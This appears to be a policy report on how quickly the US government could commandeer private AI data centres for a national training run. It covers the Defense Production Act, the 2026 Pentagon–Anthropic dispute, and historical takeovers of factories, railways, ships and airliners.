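In early 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing the Act on an AI lab. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by Friday. Other leading labs had reportedly already agreed, at least for unclassified work.

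The next day, Rozenshtein wrote that the government could describe Claude without usage limits as the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could describe it as a product it offered to nobody. He thought the broad wording of the allocation power tended to favor the government. He also cited Baker's observation that a company may agree simply because the government could use such a power.

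Anthropic held out, and the government dropped the threat. It instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, which did the opposite by treating Anthropic as a supplier to avoid. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two positions were hard to reconcile. Courts reviewed the designation under two laws and reached different results. In August a federal court in California found one version to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

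These events show how long a legal dispute over the Act can last, though they did not settle what it can compel. The ultimatum gave Anthropic three days, and the appeals court ruled 30 weeks after the deadline. A campus of 300,000 chips could complete a run of 10^27 operations in less than 15 weeks. If a lab would cooperate only under a contested order, and a court suspended that order during the case, the lawsuit could easily last longer than the training.

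### An Act about to expire

Most of the Act's powers are temporary, and the extension in force on 5 December 2026 runs out on 11 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that the December 2025 defense bill moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then moved it to 11 December as part of a stopgap spending bill, which the president signed in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). That month Donald Trump said that the Act and other existing laws were enough to control threats from AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) cites experts who warned that nobody had tested these tools on frontier models.

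Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, so another extension is likely. But it let the powers lapse for about a month in late 2025, and from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed an order giving the Commerce Department priority powers under the Selective Service Act, the law best known for the military draft. The current rules still cite that order as a second legal basis for priorities, but not for allocations. A lapse would therefore weaken rated orders for military needs and remove the allocation power.

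A bill in the House, H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would renew the Act until September 2031 and narrow it. The bill would limit the Title I powers to a national emergency declared by the president, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. An order would have to be "necessary" for national defense, rather than "necessary or appropriate", the standard in present law. Control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market could last only a year, with one extension of up to 180 days, and the maximum fine would rise to $100,000. The government could also waive procurement rules to buy critical technologies faster.

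The new conditions would barely slow a determined president, since declaring a national emergency takes only a signature. The one-year limit would constrain a permanent merger more than a single training run. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) shows that the bill's sponsor also tried in June to attach it to the annual defense bill.

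### Courts, compensation and the steel mills

Rozenshtein expects a company that objects to an order to obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges sometimes grant within days. A restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days, long enough for the judge to consider whether to suspend the government's order for longer. A cloud company fighting an ordinary rated order would have a weak case and might not get a restraining order, but a lab fighting an order to train a model would have a much better chance.

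The best-known precedent is the steel seizure of 1952. On 8 April President Truman, hoping to prevent a strike during the Korean War, ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The secretary took possession at once and told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The next day a judge refused to issue a restraining order. Another judge granted an injunction on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended it the same day. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president authority for the seizure.

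Truman lost, but the government held the mills for 55 days. If the courts again left the government in possession during the case, even an unlawful seizure might last long enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take ten days on a campus like Colossus 1. Planners could not count on the courts to allow this. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. In 1952 the Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but the government's lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

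The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Payment can come later, so it seldom delays a takeover. During the First World War, the government diverted water that a New York paper mill was entitled to use under a lease, so that a power company could generate electricity for war industries. The mill won its claim 13 years later, in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931). In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a steel buyer got nothing after the government took its supplier's entire output during the same war. An AI lab evicted from particular machines it had reserved would compare itself to the mill, while the government would compare it to the steel buyer.

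The Act protects a cloud company that breaks a customer's contract to obey an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection does not expire with the rest of the Act.

Paying for a rated order could be a more immediate problem than compensation. At the estimated rent for Anthropic's Colossus machines, 100 days would cost up to $4.1 billion. The September stopgap bars the Pentagon from starting new production or raising production rates above 2026 levels, so government lawyers would have to decide whether renting a campus for a training run counts as new production.

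### Other statutes and ordinary contracts

Some older emergency laws could give the government possession faster. The Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a priority order, with fair compensation. This power covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, and computing is more naturally a service. The Communications Act lets the president control wire communication facilities in a war or threat of war. That might cover the fibre between campuses but probably not the chips. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only to property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest.

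Congress could also write a new law. Truman asked for the powers in the Defense Production Act on 19 July 1950 and signed them into law 51 days later. In March 2020, the president signed the main Covid-19 relief law eight days after the Senate's first draft. A law that transferred private data centres would meet more resistance than one that provided money, but a frightened Congress might still pass it within weeks.

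Other countries' governments have broader standing powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that requisition property, but the regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them. Once China declares a mobilization, its National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 obliges companies and individuals to give up property that the state requisitions. Neither government has publicly used its law to take over AI chips.

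Where the owners are willing, a contract may be quicker than any of these. The other leading labs reportedly accepted the Pentagon's new terms within eight weeks of Hegseth's January memorandum, although those terms covered the use of existing models, which is simpler than lending a campus. The government can also sign a letter contract, which lets work start before the two sides settle the price. Companies will hand over a whole campus even to a rival if paid enough, as xAI did with Colossus 1.

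Antitrust law restricts cooperation among rival companies, but the Defense Production Act has a permanent provision that shields voluntary agreements the government approves. Before the government can invite companies to discuss one, the president must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. Trump used those words for munitions supply chains in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The agreement itself takes longer. The Federal Emergency Management Agency proposed one for medical supplies in May 2020 and completed it in August.

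### How long each route would take

The table estimates the time from the government's decision until an owner must comply. The ranges are judgements, and most are based on only one or two cases. They include up to a week for drafting a rated order and about two weeks for planning an allocation.

| Route | Time until the owner must comply | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a willing lab and its cloud company | 1–8 weeks | Labs' acceptance of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 |
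| Rated order for chip time already on sale, including eviction | 2–4 weeks, or 1–3 days in an emergency | Deadlines in the regulation |
| Rated order to a lab, passed on to its cloud company | 4–7 weeks | Both firms using the full time allowed |
| Voluntary agreement among several competitors | 10–14 weeks | The medical supplies agreement of 2020 |
| Allocation of machines an owner keeps for itself | 2–10 weeks | Planning, then a court fight as long as the steel case |
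| Order to train a model or hand over weights | 2–30 weeks or more, and it may fail | The Anthropic litigation |
| New statute | 1–8 weeks, plus the time for orders under it | The laws of 1950 and 2020 |
| Seizure without a statute | 1 day, but a court could end it within 3–8 weeks | The steel mills |

A government can use several of these legal routes at once. For a priority run, it could sign a contract with the lab while sending the cloud company a rated order, so the legal work might take two to four weeks. For a divided or linked run, it could send orders to all the owners on the same day, and the legal work would last until the slowest owner was bound. An owner such as Meta could argue that its machines are not for sale, which might add a month or two that a run on rented machines would avoid.

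## How long factories took to convert to war production

After an order gives the government the use of privately owned plants and machines, the government still has to convert them from their commercial use to a new one. The fullest record of how long this takes comes from the United States between 1940 and 1945, when the government turned carmakers, shipyards and thousands of smaller firms to making weapons. Three dates show how fast each conversion went: the government's decision, the first finished product and the month when output reached its full rate.

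The start of a training run falls between the last two. A tank plant could ship its first tank while much of its equipment was still missing, but pretraining can't begin until nearly all of a campus's chips work together. The machines that generate data or do reinforcement learning for a divided run are more like the tank plant, since each can start work as soon as it is ready.

### Carmakers after February 1942

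In January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Donald Nelson, chairman of the new War Production Board, told carmakers to stop building cars and light trucks for civilians after 2 February. The original date was 15 January, but it moved after more than 400 dealers met a House committee, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942). The last civilian Ford left the line on 10 February, according to a photograph in The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration*, and every manufacturer had stopped by 22 February. The industry built about 3 million cars in 1941 and, by the Department of War's count, only 139 more during the war.

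Stopping took about a month, but starting again took longer because much of the machinery could do only one job. According to *Conversion* (1942), a booklet for the public from the Office for Emergency Management, about a quarter of the industry's facilities were already making military trucks, jeeps and scout cars, which resembled its normal products. Another quarter were too specialized for any war work. The remaining half needed extensive retooling and extra machines from elsewhere before they could start. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) illustrates the gap between old and new products with the connecting rod, which took 93 operations to make for an Allison aircraft engine and 25 for a Cadillac.

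The booklet estimated that most factories took "anywhere from a few weeks to a good many months" to convert. Factories converted fastest when their old and new products were similar. A British firm that made eyelets for shoes and corsets began making aircraft rivets with almost no change to its machines. In March 1941, a shipbuilder in the United States began leasing a freight-car factory that had been closed for ten years. The factory started producing ship parts in June, and a nearby yard finished the first freighter before Christmas.

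Britain brought many of its small firms into war work by splitting products into parts. Officials divided a tank into 25,000 pieces of 5,000 different kinds and invited manufacturers to choose the ones they could make with the tools and workers they had. A larger firm then assembled the parts. This could raise costs by 10%, and the assembler had to order spares from a second supplier in case the first failed, but few machines or workers had to move. Splitting a training run across sites would likewise leave most computers where they are.

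*Victory* (1942), the US government's war bulletin, reported on 10 February that the next six months were for conversion and that an official was checking Detroit for scarce metal-working machines. Carmakers roughly kept to that schedule. By October, according to the blog post *1942 automobile industry* (2013), they were delivering war goods at a rate of $6.3 billion a year, more than 50% above the output of their best civilian year. The post doesn't source its figures, and dollar comparisons overstate war production because many contracts paid whatever the work cost plus a fee. However, employment figures also suggest that carmakers had largely converted. An undated wartime report in *Time* magazine put Detroit's arms workforce at 505,000, slightly above the 1941 peak of 498,000.

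### New plants for tanks, bombers and ships

Most of the best-known wartime producers were new plants. In 1940 William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, who was on leave to advise the government on production, asked Chrysler to build tanks. Chrysler had idle space but preferred to keep it for cars, and it did not want to be left with a useless tank plant after the war. The Army therefore agreed to pay $21 million for a new factory near Detroit that Chrysler would run. According to *Enough and On Time* (Bos and Talbot, 2001), the two sides signed the contract on 15 August 1940, ground preparation began on 11 September, and workers moved in the heavy machinery in late January, before the last wall was up. The first tanks drove out on 24 April 1941, about eight months after the contract. *American Tanks*, a press report of the time, had said that operations would begin within thirteen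 months.

Chrysler hired the architect Albert Kahn to design the building. During construction, Chrysler's engineers planned the plant's layout and tools and worked with the Army on the tank. The Army judged the tank in their first blueprints obsolete before production began, so they switched to a larger one, the M3. The plant had shipped 500 tanks by early December 1941. It then changed over to the M4 Sherman without stopping the line and reached its record of 907 tanks a month in December 1942.

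Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which built B-24 bombers, had a harder start. The Army Air Corps issued letters of intent on 21 February 1941, and the first bomber appeared on 10 September 1942, according to the *Chronology* in a history of the plant and its workers' housing. Between September 1940 and December 1941 the Army released eight design changes, each of which disrupted Ford's plans for making the parts, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. The rural area around the plant also had too few homes. In August 1942 state police evicted workers who were camping nearby, and the first public dormitories did not open until February 1943. In April 1943 Ford agreed to send some work to other manufacturers, but in August the Army was still confronting the company over missed schedules.

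Willow Run reached its full rate of one bomber every 63 minutes in March 1944, more than three years after the letters of intent. Employment had peaked at 42,506 in June 1943 and fell to 28,411 by June 1944, so adding workers had not been enough to reach that rate. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes some of the changes that helped, such as replacing riveted parts with cast ones and using more precise, longer-lasting hard steel dies.

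Liberty ships were cargo ships of a single simple design. President Roosevelt announced the programme in January 1941, and a Baltimore yard delivered the first ship on 30 December, 244 days after laying its keel. Yards later cut the average building time to about 42 days. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) tracks monthly output using the records of the Maritime Commission, which was in charge of the yards. Output per hour of labour fell at first, because new workers were learning and many ships were unfinished, then rose steadily from the end of 1942. Total output peaked in late 1943.

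| Case | Decision | First output | Full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car industry | January 1942 | Military trucks already in production | Past its best civilian year by October 1942 (9 months) |
| Freight-car plant making ship parts | March 1941 | First ship by Christmas 1941 (9 months) | One ship a week by early 1942 (about 11 months) |
| Chrysler tank arsenal | August 1940 | April 1941 (8 months) | December 1942 (28 months) |
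| Willow Run bombers | February 1941 | September 1942 (19 months) | March 1944 (37 months) |
| Liberty ships | January 1941 | December 1941 (11 months) | Late 1943 (about 35 months) |

The three large new programmes took 8 to 19 months to make their first deliveries and another 18 to 24 months to reach peak production. The peak dates partly reflect demand, since the Army kept raising its quotas after Pearl Harbor. Still, these producers were far from their full rate even once they had a building, tools and a workforce.

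### Too many urgent orders

The first shortage was of machine tools, the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal. Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, recalled that the tank arsenal never had all the tools its schedules called for. By September 1942, however, fewer production lines were stopping for lack of tools, according to the government survey archived by the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Factories had received record numbers of new tools and had found uses for many old ones.

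A shortage of materials and parts replaced it, and the government's system for deciding which orders came first made the shortage worse. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the home front, explains how the system failed. From the summer of 1940, military buyers could attach a priority rating to an order, and suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first. A contractor could pass the rating on to its orders for anything it judged necessary for the work. Buyers had every reason to give their own orders the top rating, and contractors did the same with their subcontractors.

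Priority ratings originally ran from A to C, with ten steps in each. As more orders received the top rating, officials split it into ten, then added AA and AAA above it. After Pearl Harbor, Congress gave the armed services almost unlimited money, and in the first half of 1942 they placed over $100 billion of contracts, more than the economy had produced in its best year. In June, manufacturers were sending Washington as many as 130,000 priority applications a week. Ratings allowed firms to buy more steel and copper than existed, so a rating became what *Defensive War* calls a "hunting license", which did not guarantee that a firm would get the materials.

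The shortages then spread from one programme to the next. Merchant shipbuilding took steel from the Navy, the Navy took aluminium from aircraft production, and the synthetic-rubber programme took valves from escort ships. That summer and autumn scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, closed briefly when materials or parts ran out. A firm with more top-rated orders for a part than it could fill at once had to fill them in the order they arrived, so the Navy could receive electrical equipment for a ship that was a year from launch while an urgent Army programme waited. Reviewers at the War Production Board also found shipyards holding steel that they would not be able to use for another 18 months.

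Part of the remedy was to order less. According to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, the Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, about what industry delivered. The Board also tried to replace ratings with quotas. Its first attempt, the Production Requirements Plan, became compulsory for metal-using firms in mid-1942. Each plant had to report everything it made and needed, and the Board had to decide how much of each material the plant would get. The Board could not handle the volume of decisions, and the Army opposed the plan.

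The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced on 2 November 1942, covered only steel, copper and aluminium. The Army, the Navy and other large claimants told the Board how much of each metal they needed. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each claimant a quota, and the claimant had to cut its programme to fit. Claimants divided their quotas among their contractors, who divided their shares among subcontractors. Each order carried an allotment number down to the mill, much like a ration ticket. Misuse could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

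The plan came partly into force on 1 April 1943 and fully on 1 July, eight months after it was announced and more than a year after the ratings had broken down. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found a possible reason for the delay in the files of Ferdinand Eberstadt, the banker who designed the plan. The files are almost entirely about staffing, because few people both understood how to control materials and were willing to move to Washington. Eberstadt lost his job in a power struggle before the plan took effect.

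Munitions output rose from about $32 billion in 1942 to $56 billion in 1943, and many historians credit the plan with rescuing the war effort. Using monthly figures, Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. They think the early delays mostly reflected the time it takes to build plants, and that high profits drew firms into war work. Their statistical tests found no significant effect from the plan, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small one. The timing is harder to dispute, and it suggests that a system that takes eight months to set up may arrive after the emergency has passed.

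### What conversion did to productivity

The economist Simon Kuznets estimated during the war that war industries were only about 75% as efficient in the first half of 1943 as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. Tank plants were two or three years old, while tractor makers had decades of experience. Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that Kuznets had to rely on many guesses, but later research also finds that factories lost efficiency when they changed products and then improved rapidly.

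Alexander Field, an economic historian, argues that overall productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war because firms had to make unfamiliar goods at short notice, and shortages and hoarding left workers and machines idle. Ethan Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, studied individual aircraft plants and found that a surge in orders raised productivity, especially where plants were already close to capacity. Managers responded by improving their methods, outsourcing more work and reducing absenteeism. The two findings are compatible because Field compares wartime manufacturing with what came before it, while Ilzetzki follows plants that had already switched to war production. For a short project, the initial loss matters more, because there may be no time to make up for it.

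### The Manhattan Project

Advocates of a national AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 and tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, 35 months later. Administrative setup took little of that time. General Leslie Groves took charge on 17 September 1942, and within two days he had got Nelson to agree to the AAA rating and approved the purchase of land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the uranium plants. The Army chose Los Alamos, New Mexico, for the weapons laboratory in November and Hanford, Washington, for the plutonium reactors in January 1943.

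Construction accounts for much of the rest. An electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, begun in February 1943, sent its first enriched uranium to Los Alamos about a year later. Even with the top priority rating, the project could not get enough copper, so the Treasury lent it more than 14,000 tons of silver to wind the plant's magnets. The uranium bomb's simple design was ready by May 1945, but the bomb could not be completed until there was enough enriched uranium.

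Scientific problems also delayed the plutonium bomb. Hanford's first reactor started in September 1944 and soon shut itself down, because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. Engineers solved the problem by adding fuel in spare room they had built into the reactor. In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos had learned that Hanford's plutonium would not work in the simple design, so physicists spent the next year developing a far harder one, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. The Army tested this design in July 1945.

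A run that only matched the existing frontier would face neither kind of delay. A run of 10^28 operations would be more like the plutonium bomb, because it would need testing first. The most useful Manhattan Project figure for estimating lead time may be the five weeks it took the district to get the top priority rating after it was created.

### Ventilators in 2020

Ventilator production during the Covid-19 pandemic is a modern comparison for the wartime record. On 27 March 2020 President Trump told officials to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. The company had already been working for a week with Ventec, a small ventilator maker. It delivered the first machines from an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, in mid-April, about three weeks after the order, and completed a contract for 30,000 around the beginning of September.

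That is much faster than Willow Run, for reasons that would also help a government combine chips quickly. Ventec had a finished design, and General Motors had a building, workers and suppliers that the pandemic had left mostly idle. But five months was still too long for the emergency, because by summer hospitals needed fewer ventilators than officials had feared, and many of the new ones went into the national stockpile.

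### What carries over to chips

A data centre needs no retooling to train a different model, because the same chips can serve answers or train, given the right software. The nearest wartime equivalent is the military truck, which the Army could buy from existing civilian production lines. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that growth in most kinds of munitions sped up sharply in January 1942. Vehicles were an exception, probably because factories could already make so many of them. The 8 to 19 months that the new plants needed would apply mainly to a government that insisted on a new, secure campus instead of using campuses already in operation.

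Ratings could cause the same trouble as in 1942, since firms still pass them down to suppliers. One rated order for one priority run would cause little confusion. But if the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several labs all held orders for chips at the top rating, DX, a cloud company could no longer use the rating to decide which customer to serve first. Current rules rank equal orders by delivery date instead of arrival, which fixes one of the 1942 problems but does not increase the supply of chips.

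For a divided or linked run, the government could borrow from the Controlled Materials Plan and give each user a monthly quota of chip time. It would deal with a handful of large owners, whereas the Production Requirements Plan covered some 30,000 plants. Officials would still have to decide which existing uses to cut, and agencies would still have reason to request more than they need and keep the surplus. The government would also need staff who understand clusters, and most of those people work for the companies that would receive the quotas.

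Other parts can run short even when chips are plentiful. In 1942 shipyards could have enough steel and still wait for valves. Similarly, a campus with enough chips could wait for optical cables, network switches or transformers. A linked run is more exposed to these shortages because it needs equipment between sites that the owners may never have installed, whereas a priority run uses a network that already works.

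The slow rise in bomber output at Willow Run most closely resembles bring-up, the work of installing, testing and debugging a cluster until it is reliable enough for a long run. Ford could deliver its first bombers while workers were still learning, but a single faulty machine can halt pretraining across a campus. Engineers who already run a campus know its usual faults. If the government moved a lab to another company's machines, those engineers would work for a competitor, and the lab's own engineers would have to learn the machines.

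## How fast governments have taken over railways, ships and aircraft

Unlike a carmaker in 1942, a cloud company already sells what the government would want, which is time on its chips. In that respect, rented chips are more like a railway or a merchant fleet than a factory, and governments have taken over transport several times.

In those takeovers, the government sometimes gained control within a day or two, meaning that owners had to follow its orders. Integration took longer. It meant making equipment from many owners work as one system, with shared vehicles, common schedules and interchangeable parts. A priority run needs control but very little integration, while a linked run needs a great deal of both.

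### American railways, 1917–1920

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, railway executives formed a board to run their lines voluntarily as one network. According to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Administration, U.S.*, they pooled some freight cars and coal supplies but struggled to unify the rest or to raise enough money. By November the country was 148,000 freight cars short, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2024).

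On 26 December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson signed a proclamation that put the railways under federal control from noon on the 28th. He relied on a 1916 law that let a president take over transport systems in wartime, whereas Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The railway companies' directors and staff kept running the trains under the company names until the new director general, William McAdoo, ordered otherwise.

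According to his *Report to the President* (1918), McAdoo took charge of 2,905 companies with about 1.7 million workers, in a winter so severe that the railways almost stopped in January. His staff first worked on the eastern lines, where about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal were stuck. He considered all his plans tentative until March, when Congress approved a $500 million working fund. The same law also suspended the rules against pooling among railways (Financial History).

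The government integrated the railways gradually. McAdoo grouped the lines into seven regions and required the regional directors to cut ties with their old companies. Passengers could use a ticket on any line between two cities. Officials sent freight by the shortest route, whoever owned the track, and in one western territory they rerouted 8,999 cars in about 60 days, saving 195 miles on each. McAdoo wrote on 3 September 1918 that many of his changes dated from the previous two months, so they came at least six months after the takeover.

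Introducing standard equipment took even longer. The railways reportedly owned 2,023 styles of freight car, and a repair shop often had to telegraph for parts when another company's car broke down. McAdoo's staff agreed on 12 standard types and ordered 100,000 cars, equal to only about 4% of the 2.4 million in service, but the first were not due until September.

In the meantime, the railways could pool their old cars because American lines already used the same track width and couplings. McAdoo reported that the average carload was 14% heavier in April 1918 than a year earlier, but he was judging his own work, and April was too early for most of his changes to have helped. Better evidence is that the car shortage had become a small surplus by late 1918, after the government reallocated 850,000 cars.

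### American merchant ships, 1942

President Franklin D. Roosevelt created the War Shipping Administration by *Executive Order 9054* on 7 February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor. The order made the ships under the agency's control "a pool" for the armed forces, other agencies and the Allies. It also gave the agency the shipping powers of the Maritime Commission, an existing regulator, and as many of the commission's staff as the administrator needed. The agency therefore avoided much of the hiring that may have slowed the Controlled Materials Plan later that year.

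Owners mostly cooperated voluntarily until 18 April, when a general order made every American ship subject to requisition, according to the War Shipping Administration's *U.S. Merchant Marine at War*. That was ten weeks after Roosevelt's order, but the government had received some ships sooner. US Maritime Administration (MARAD) record cards show that the Waterman company delivered a ship in New York on 1 March and then operated it as the government's agent, and that American-Hawaiian delivered the *Montanan* in Baltimore on 9 April. Another line delivered the *Tulsa* in North Carolina on 25 April. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9387* (1943) recorded that the government had requisitioned nearly the whole merchant fleet by October 1943.

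About 130 shipping companies eventually operated vessels for the government in return for fixed fees. The agency decided where the ships went, using daily reports that its staff compiled from cables sent by ports around the world. It also filled space that separate owners would have left empty. In 1943 dockers in New York loaded extra cargo onto ships that had called there to join convoys and onto the decks of tankers. The agency estimated that this added about 125 Liberty ships' worth of cargo in that port alone.

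The agency took about a year to get its fleet running smoothly. In late 1942, crew shortages delayed as many as 18 ships in a fortnight. A year later, they delayed one or two. The agency credited its own methods for much of the improvement, but Allied navies were also sinking more submarines and shipyards were delivering far more ships. By early 1944, 23% of the agency's dry-cargo fleet had come from existing American owners, while 70% was newly built.

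This pool of ships resembles a divided training run because each ship did a separate job. The government could use each ship as soon as it was available, and a late ship delayed only its own cargo.

### British ships for the Falklands, 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. On about 3 April, British officials prepared a briefing on requisitioning the liner *Canberra* (Ministry of Defence file *Falklands*, 1982). The government ordered the requisition on the evening of 4 April, according to the task force commander's report in *The London Gazette* (1982). It used the royal prerogative, powers that ministers can exercise without an act of Parliament. *Canberra* left Southampton on 9 April with about three battalions of marines and paratroops (Royal Museums Greenwich).

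By 16 June 1982 the British government had requisitioned 24 ships and chartered 28 for the Falklands War, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1982). According to the *Battle Atlas of the Falklands War 1982*, it chartered ships that were available and requisitioned those already under contract to someone else. A government could do the same with computing power, renting idle chips and requisitioning only those already under contract to other customers.

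Unlike chips, many of the ships needed physical changes. Engineers designed and built helicopter decks in days, according to the UK Government's (1982) white paper on the campaign. Chapman's *Merchant Ships Conversion for R.A.S* describes equipping the ships to take on fuel and stores at sea. The Navy often had no detailed drawings, so inspectors visited ships as far away as Germany and the Mediterranean, and found some unsuitable. Where dockyards could not test a new fitting, engineers examined the welds and relied on their own judgement.

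The container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* took about ten days to convert and sailed on 25 April, according to the blog Think Defence. The longest conversion took 16 days, and the U.S. Naval Institute notes that the haste produced imperfect designs.

Preparation decided how well the merchant ships could work with the fleet. The Navy had designed and stored refuelling gear for a class of BP tankers, with a NATO war in mind. The most complex version lets a warship take fuel from behind a tanker, and the Navy had fitted and tested it on only two of the tankers. Britain chartered eight tankers of this class for the Falklands, but this version took too long to manufacture, so the other six could refuel warships only through the Navy's own supply ships.

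British troops landed on 21 May, 47 days after the order. That included an 8,000-mile voyage, during which crews practised working together, so integration required less time than that.

### Airliners on call, 2021

The US Civil Reserve Air Fleet is the closest thing to a takeover agreed in advance. Airlines sign contracts in peacetime promising to provide aircraft and crews, and in return they can compete for the Pentagon's ordinary passenger and cargo business.

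On 22 August 2021, eight days into the evacuation of Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called up 18 aircraft from six airlines through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (Department of Defense, 2021). They began flying the next day (Host, *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions*). They carried evacuees onward from staging bases and did not fly into Kabul. The fleet had been activated only twice before, for the two wars with Iraq (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

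The airlines had very little to integrate. Each aircraft could fly its own route with its own crew, and the six companies were asked for only 18 aircraft in total.

| Case | Order | First use by the state | Working as one system | Gap after first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | 26 December 1917 | 28 December 1917 | Many shared services by July–August 1918; first standard cars due in September | 6–8 months |
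| US merchant ships | 7 February 1942 | By 1 March 1942 | Smooth running during 1943 | About a year |
| Falklands ships | 4 April 1982 | 9 April 1982 | Landing on 21 May 1982 | 6 weeks, including the voyage |
| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | 22 August 2021 | 23 August 2021 | Separate flights, with little to integrate | None |

### Where the comparison fails

A shipping pool that is missing a tenth of its ships can still carry roughly nine-tenths of the cargo, whereas one failed chip can halt pretraining. The transport record is therefore a good guide to how fast a government could gain control of chips, and to a divided run, but a poor guide to a linked run. Of the four cases, the railways come closest to a linked run, since trains had to cross other companies' tracks. However, the railways McAdoo took over already shared a track width, and rival companies' clusters may have much less in common.

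Unlike ships, chips also don't have to reach port or be fitted with a new deck before a government can use them. The customer using them does need time to save its work and move its data, which could be quick for a batch of experiments but slower for a service with millions of users.

### What made the quick takeovers quick

Advance contracts explain much of the speed in 2021. The closest public equivalent for AI data centres is the government reserve of computing that OpenAI asked Congress for, which is still only a proposal. Britain took a cheaper approach after the Falklands War. It had features for a helicopter deck built into the ship that replaced *Atlantic Conveyor*, which an Argentine missile had sunk, and obtained an option to use the new ship in exercises for a period each year. A government could buy a similar option on a data-centre campus and practise moving a lab onto it.

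In all four cases, most of the people who ran the equipment kept running it for the government. Most railway staff kept their jobs, shipping companies became paid agents, and the merchant crews who sailed to the Falklands were volunteers. A government taking over AI data centres would have the same advantage, as long as the owner keeps operating the campus. The lab's researchers are harder to keep, since a rated order cannot stop them from resigning.

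Every frontier run also gives a lab unintended practice for a priority run on the same campus, and Anthropic's move onto xAI's Colossus 1 in 2026 gave two rival companies some experience of sharing a site. Rivals have had far less reason to practise pretraining one model together across their campuses. The government could order them to start, but it would have to allow for mistakes like those the Navy made in 1982, even though engineers then had some equipment in store.

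Cloud companies already have contracts and prices, which partly settle what the government would pay them. Wilson's government had to rely on a formula, offering each railway its average annual net operating income over the three years to June 1917. That suited companies with fairly steady earnings, but it would suit AI companies badly. A firm whose income doubles every year would receive only 58% of its latest year's income, so it would probably contest the formula.

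### What the takeovers cost

The takeovers hurt customers first. William McAdoo, who ran the railways for the US government during the First World War, cut passenger trains that had run more than 47 million miles a year in the West and the East, and raised freight rates by an average of 25%. In 1942 and early 1943, only 16% of the War Shipping Administration's capacity went to raw materials and civilian goods for the United States, and Americans had less coffee and sugar. The airliners called up in 2021 were a much smaller loss, and the Pentagon expected no major effect on commercial flights, according to the news site HSToday.

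A priority run would be closer to the airliners. A campus of 300,000 H100-equivalents was less than 2% of the roughly 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. Merging 4 million would have taken a quarter of them and displaced many more customers.

Owners and governments also argued for years about compensation. Eight months after the takeover, the railways still had no signed compensation agreement, though McAdoo had advanced them about $204 million. In 1942 the War Shipping Administration set the basic charter rate for older ships at $4 a ton, compared with a world market rate of $10.20 the year before, because it excluded the extra value created by the war. Shipowners thought its rates were too low, while the Comptroller General, who audits federal spending, thought they were too high. A board of three judges broadly supported the agency in December 1943.

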